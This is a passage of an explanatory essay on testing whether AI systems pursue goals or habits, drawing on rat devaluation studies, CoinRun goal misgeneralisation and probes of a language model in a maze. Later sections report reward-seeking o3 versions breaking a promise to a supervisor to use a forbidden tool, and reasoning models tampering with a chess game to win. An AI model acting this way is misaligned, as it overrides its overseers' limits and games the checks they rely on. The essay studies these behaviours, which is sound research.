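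In the second row, naming the top-right square puts an X in the bottom right, and naming the bottom-right square puts an X in the top right. The minimax player names the bottom-right square and wins. The stored table names the top-right square and loses, like Levine's rewired thermostat. Kenton and colleagues' definition concerns this kind of change, in which the goal stays the same and only the effects of the actions differ.

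Reversing the winning rule is a worse test than swapping the two squares. Without the minus signs, the stored table would score higher than the minimax player, 0.92 against 0.51. Three of the five moves draw and only two lose, so always losing is less likely to be an accident than always drawing. An observer could also say that the table's goal was always to complete a row. The table would then score 1.61 again under the reversed rule, and the minimax player would seem to have changed its goal. The observer couldn't say this after the swap, because the table no longer completes the row.

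The causal definition also depends on when the change happens. If someone swaps the squares before computing the table, the table will contain the right moves. The table and the person who computes it can therefore adapt as a combined system, but the table alone can't. MacDermott and colleagues' essay treats the speed of adaptation as one of several dimensions of agency. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. Speed matters a lot for safety because a system that adapts only when its makers rebuild it can't get around an obstacle they put in its way during a task.

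### In the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that none of these measures can be objective, because the observer chooses which variables to include and which goals to test, and could always consider more detailed goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. Someone must decide exactly what counts as trying before measuring whether a language model is trying to stop people from getting administrator access to its server.

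MEG gives 0 in two of the paper's examples because the mouse's choices make no difference to the result. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it goes. These examples are less of a problem than they seem, because 0 is a reasonable answer as long as we read it as "no evidence of a goal" and not as "no goal".

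Its example with two mice is harder to answer. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, we can't model either as an agent in a fixed environment. We have to assume something about how they reason about each other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Tic-tac-toe is easier to handle because players take turns and see the whole board, but the scores above still depended on assuming good play afterwards. We would need many such assumptions for an AI system that works with people and other AI systems.

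The paper also expresses doubt that looking inside a system would help. It describes an experiment in which up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two artificial tasks, and a classifier was then trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The paper concludes that the same goal can take too many different forms inside a network for a probe to recognise. This is weak evidence against inspection in general, because the classifier was given only raw weights. The probes in the chess and Sokoban studies succeeded by using a network's activity in particular positions, though they detected planned moves and routes rather than goals.

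The best reply to the paper is that a formal measure makes the observer's choices explicit. Two people who agree on the variables, the options and the candidate goals will get the same MEG for the same behaviour. If two people get different values, they can see which choice is responsible. Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, and we still measure it. The comparison is imperfect because physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, and there is no general rule for converting between choices of variables. The theorem about nearer and more distant outcomes is a small step towards such a rule.

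The paper accepts that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly and apply the measures only in suitable settings. For a chess engine, researchers would need to state that its high score for goal-directedness towards checkmate was measured among legal moves, since its games can't show what it would do with other options.

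## Experiments that separate a goal from a habit

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or only because it has pressed in that place many times before. Watching it press doesn't show which, just as watching an engine's games doesn't show what it would do with other options. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have told the two apart by changing how much the rat values the food and seeing whether the pressing changes.

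### Spoiling the food

Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. Rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then remove the lever, feed one group pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes the rats ill and leaves them averse to the pellets. A second group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it still wants the pellets. Both groups then return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

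If the first group presses less than the second, the rats must have learned that pressing produces pellets, and they press only while they value pellets. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) calls this a goal-directed action. If the two groups press equally, the pressing is a habit triggered by the lever and the box, and the rat keeps working for food it would refuse to eat.

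The lever delivers no pellets in the last stage because otherwise a rat could press out of habit, taste a pellet, and gradually learn to press less. Without that feedback, an immediate drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the rat learned separately.

Experimenters can also devalue a reward by serving a lot of it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes mice that had 45 minutes with the flavoured drink they normally earned by pressing, and on another day 45 minutes with a different flavour. After limited training, they pressed significantly less on the day they were given the flavour they normally earned. They drank about as much on both days, so a full stomach doesn't explain the difference.

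The companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the food alone and breaks the link between act and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that the experimenter starts giving the animal the same food whether or not it presses. The food is as good as ever, but pressing no longer makes a difference, and the animal presses less. We can write what a press is worth as

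(chance of food after pressing − chance of food without pressing) × value of the food.

Suppose pressing a lever gives an animal a 50% chance of a pellet worth 10, and not pressing gives it no chance. A press is then worth 5. Devaluation lowers the pellet's value to 0. Degradation raises the chance of a pellet without pressing to 50%, so pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. Either change makes a press worth 0. An animal that passes both tests, by pressing less after each change, uses both the pellet's value and the effect of pressing on the chance of getting one.

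In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw connects these tests to model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. A model-based system adjusts to either change automatically, while a model-free one must relearn first. An online essay, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, draws the same contrast between Shah's two tic-tac-toe players. A reader replied that powerful model-free systems, including AlphaZero's network without its search, still seem fairly goal-directed, and that there is a smooth range between the two.

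The animal results support the idea of a range, because the same action can change from goal-directed to habitual and back. Rats that can press a lever whenever they like may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton's team found that rats whose lever worked only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. These rats had earned food in only half of the tones. When every tone brought food, the pressing became a habit, perhaps because rats stop attending to what they do once the reward is certain. An unexpected reward or a new setting can make a habitual action goal-directed again. People may be harder to push into habits. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five attempts to create habits in healthy people through very long training, all of which failed. A devaluation result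 therefore applies to one action after a certain amount of training, and may not hold for the whole animal.

### The same test for a learning program

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned devaluation into a test for learning programs. An agent learns to walk through a space with an exit at each end. Exit 1 gives 4 points and exit 2 gives 2, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 3%. From a starting point 12 steps from both exits, exit 1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹² = 2.8 points and exit 2 is worth 1.4, so a trained agent walks to exit 1.

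The experimenters then cut the reward at exit 1 to 1 point. They let the agent discover this while a one-way passage keeps it near that exit, then return it to the middle, from where exit 1 is now worth 0.7. An agent that plans with an up-to-date model should turn towards exit 2 immediately, even though it has had no new experience of the middle.

On a small grid, a program that learned a model and planned thoroughly did exactly that. Q-learning had to relearn, and its failures while relearning were equivalent to about 39,500 training steps. A third program learned the same kind of model but updated only one value per step, and its failures were equivalent to about 1,700 training steps. So the benefit of a model depends on how fully the program uses it. MuZero fell short of the ideal on a similar test, possibly because its search stops after a limited number of steps and then relies on the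 value head, which may still hold the old value.

Two later papers refined the test. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) points out that most learners adapt once they can explore the whole space again, so eventual adaptation is little evidence that a program plans. The test is informative earlier, when the agent has seen only the changed exit. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) addresses agents that learn from stored experience, which still contains the old reward. It proposes deleting old records from the area that changed.

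### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

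Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. In a second game, agents learned to walk to a yellow line in a maze, but nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89% of the time.

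More varied training largely fixes the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped a lot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how misleading a success rate can be. An agent trained the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because it often bumped into the coin on the way. The trained agent's success rate is therefore little evidence that it was even partly looking for coins. In one level it jumped up and down forever with the coin behind it.

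These experiments show that the agents weren't pursuing the coin, but they are weaker evidence that the agents were pursuing anything else. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall, and moving right could easily be a habit. They also found that the part of the network that estimates value had learned to favour a location, while the part that picks actions had not, so it isn't clear which part we should use to identify the agent's goal. A devaluation test would help. The experimenters could start the agent near the right-hand end, let it learn that reaching the end now loses it points, and then put it back at the left. If it still ran right, its behaviour would be better described as a habit.

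### Chess from an unfamiliar start

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row but keeps the aim of the game. It therefore tests whether a network can pursue the usual outcome when its memorised openings are useless. Mészáros and colleagues entered the searchless network from their Horde experiment in tournaments against five weak settings of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, although more than 99% of its moves were legal. Its Lichess rating was nearly the same in ordinary chess (1,550) and Chess960 (1,571). They suggest that people also depend on familiar openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position.

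Chess960 has the same winning condition as standard chess, so a drop in strength indicates a loss of skill but doesn't show whether the network has a goal. The same is true of a more extreme test on boards with up to fifteen knights, where about 90% of the network's moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. Its knowledge of how the pieces move generalized much better than its knowledge of how to win with them.

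Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, argues that pattern-matching explains most of the success of language models trained on chess. Tang trained a tiny model, with 25 million weights, only on positions and their best moves. On 300 checkmate puzzles, it found the right move in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a model more than a hundred times larger. A version trained only on positions from Stockfish's games found the right move in 2.2%. Much of that gap may come from the amount of training rather than extreme dependence on familiar material, since this version had seen about 55,000 positions and the puzzle-trained models more than 13 million.

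Tang also told ChessGPT how many moves away the checkmate was. A person can use this information to rule out slow moves, but the model's accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which could be chance. The model might not work towards checkmate, or it might have been unable to use the information.

### A language model in a maze, with probes

One way to avoid this difficulty is to find out what a system believes before judging what it is trying to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal square.

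The researchers first tested the model's behaviour. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

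The key still had some influence on the model's behaviour after it had become useless, much as a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. But the model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with the useless key and no door, so the habit was small and its behaviour mostly served the task.

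Next, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probes got roughly 70–75% of squares right, placing the agent and the goal near their true positions but reconstructing walls poorly. The researchers then compared each of the agent's moves with the best move on the reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

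That figure calls for some caution because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so a random move would frequently count as right on the reconstructed map. The share was 88% in fairly open grids and only 37% in the most maze-like ones, where a random move is less likely to count as right. When the researchers changed the activity, the model's moves changed only if they did so in every layer at once. They had found a map inside the model but hadn't established that the model uses it to choose its moves.

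### Whose wishes does the model serve?

A language model trained on graded tasks may try to do what the user wants or what the grader will reward. These usually coincide, so behaviour alone doesn't show which one the model is pursuing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed.

They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set said that the grader rewards one way of writing a list in code and that users prefer another. The other set said the reverse. The documents described only what each party wants and never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and measured

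rate of a style when the grader likes it and users don't − rate of the same style when users like it and the grader doesn't.

A large positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The parties' preferences must conflict, because in early trials with only one party, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would approve, and adopted it. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the leadership and users respectively. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four kinds of task.

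They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
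|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The version from late in training mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, much more than the early version did. The grader's influence on coding style also grew during training, while the model's behavior in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little.

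The experiment most resembles contingency degradation, because it changes which act brings approval without changing the value of approval. The late version passes this test, so its promise-breaking wasn't a fixed habit. This is some of the best evidence that a trained network's behaviour depends on an outcome it represents, in this case one its developers didn't intend. It doesn't show that the model values approval for its own sake, since the model might seek approval to avoid being changed. The result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs they described.

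### Language models that tampered with a chess game

In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues reported that some reasoning models, when asked to beat a chess engine, interfered with the game instead of just playing it. Their paper, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, treats this as meeting the wording of a task in a way the person who set it didn't intend.

The opposing engine could only make legal moves. The models played worse chess but could do much more than make legal moves, and some of them did. Omohundro's argument would lead us to expect this of a system that compares ways of winning without limiting itself to moves.

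It is less clear what goal these models had. They might have aimed to get a win recorded, to get approval from whoever checks the result, or to satisfy the most literal reading of the request. A model whose goal was to win at chess would not achieve it by tampering with the game, because winning at chess requires following the rules.

### A test for each requirement

Experimenters could test a system that searches against the five requirements from Omohundro's argument, one at a time. A trained system can be copied exactly, so an untouched copy can serve as the baseline, as Schulz and Scheuber recommend. Each test also needs a comparison that changes something equally noticeable but irrelevant. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses this principle, checking that an agent's choice changes with the deciding fact but not with irrelevant cues.

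| Requirement | What the experimenter changes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Control of action | The inner score of one option | An equally large change to unrelated activity |
| Sensitivity to outcomes | The winning condition | A rule change that doesn't affect who wins |
| Content about the world | The scorer, so that the recorded result differs from the real one | A new scorer that records correctly |
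| Open choice of means | An action off the board that secures the win | The same action, with no effect |
| Persistence | Delays, interruptions and surroundings | The same task without a break |

If raising the score of a bad move makes the system play it, and the comparison change doesn't, the score controls the action. The edits to the Sokoban network's plans came close to this test. An equally useful test is to give every position the same score. A program like AlphaZero then falls back on its policy output, and whatever good play remains comes from stored answers. If nothing changes at all, the experimenters may have identified the wrong numbers as the score, or the system may hold the same information in several places. A positive result doesn't show what the score stands for.

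Another experiment **reverses the winning condition**. The experimenters tell the system that checkmate now loses, and they withhold all results, just as the lever delivers no food. A system that starts avoiding checkmate at once is sensitive to the outcome. One that keeps giving checkmate may be acting from habit, may be unable to use the announcement, or may have had checkmate itself as its goal. To test whether it understands the new rule, the experimenters can ask it who won some finished games under that rule. To distinguish habit from a goal of checkmate, they can restore the old rule and swap the effects of two of its moves, as with the swapped squares in tic-tac-toe, because only a system that aims for checkmate will adapt.

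Poor play after the reversal may also reflect incompetence, which is why *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures models relative to their own abilities. Suppose random play wins 20% of reversed games and two systems each win 35%. Tests of their individual skills suggest that the first could win 40% and the second 80%. The first has therefore gained 15 of a possible 20 percentage points over random play, and the second 15 of a possible 60. The 35% win rate is good evidence of effort only for the first system.

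One experiment would tell the system that a faulty program will record every draw as a win, while the tournament organisers will go by what happened on the board. If the system starts playing for draws, it is pursuing the recorded result. That could still be a goal about the world, as with the register inside Omohundro's robot. If it keeps playing for real wins, its behaviour is harder to interpret, because an ordinary engine, which has no input for this information, would do the same. The experimenters would also need to show that the system can tell a real game from an imitation and cares which it is in. For example, they could tell it that today's game is a rehearsal and see whether it holds back a surprise prepared for the tournament, as a tournament player would.

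In a sealed environment, the experimenters could add a harmless button that ends the game and counts as a win. A system that presses it only when it works is treating it as a means. One that presses it just as often when it does nothing is behaving like the model with the useless key. A system that never presses it may have failed to detect it, or may be treating it as unreliable or as cheating, so the experimenters should tell one copy that the button is allowed and another that it is forbidden. An ordinary engine can't take this test, because the requirement is about options that nobody listed. Engineers could add the button to the engine's list of moves, and it would then press the button whenever its search scored that as a win, but the engineers would have supplied the option.

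**Experiments can vary time and setting.** Suppose winning the first game ends a match, while losing it leads to five more games that the system has a 60% chance of winning each. Losing on purpose then brings three expected wins instead of one. A system that counts only the present game will try to win it, but so will one that can't calculate the expected wins, so experimenters should test that ability separately. They can also interrupt a task to test whether the goal persists. *Technical Report* (2025) found that the longer language-model agents had spent on an instrumental phase, the further their stated goals moved from the original one, usually to a mixture of the two. Reminding such an agent of its original goal would help show whether it has changed the goal or lost track of it. Bouton reports that habits depend more on their surroundings than goal-directed actions do, so changing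 the setting can help distinguish them. Behaviour that disappears when the board looks different was probably a response to the old board, though behaviour that survives could still be a habit triggered by something both settings share.

Experiments like these are harder to interpret with language models than with rats, because the models' training data includes descriptions of them. Schulz and Scheuber plan a devaluation test for a language-model agent that includes a copy given only a description of the training instead of the training itself. If that copy behaves like the trained one, the result may show only what the model predicts an agent in such a story would do.
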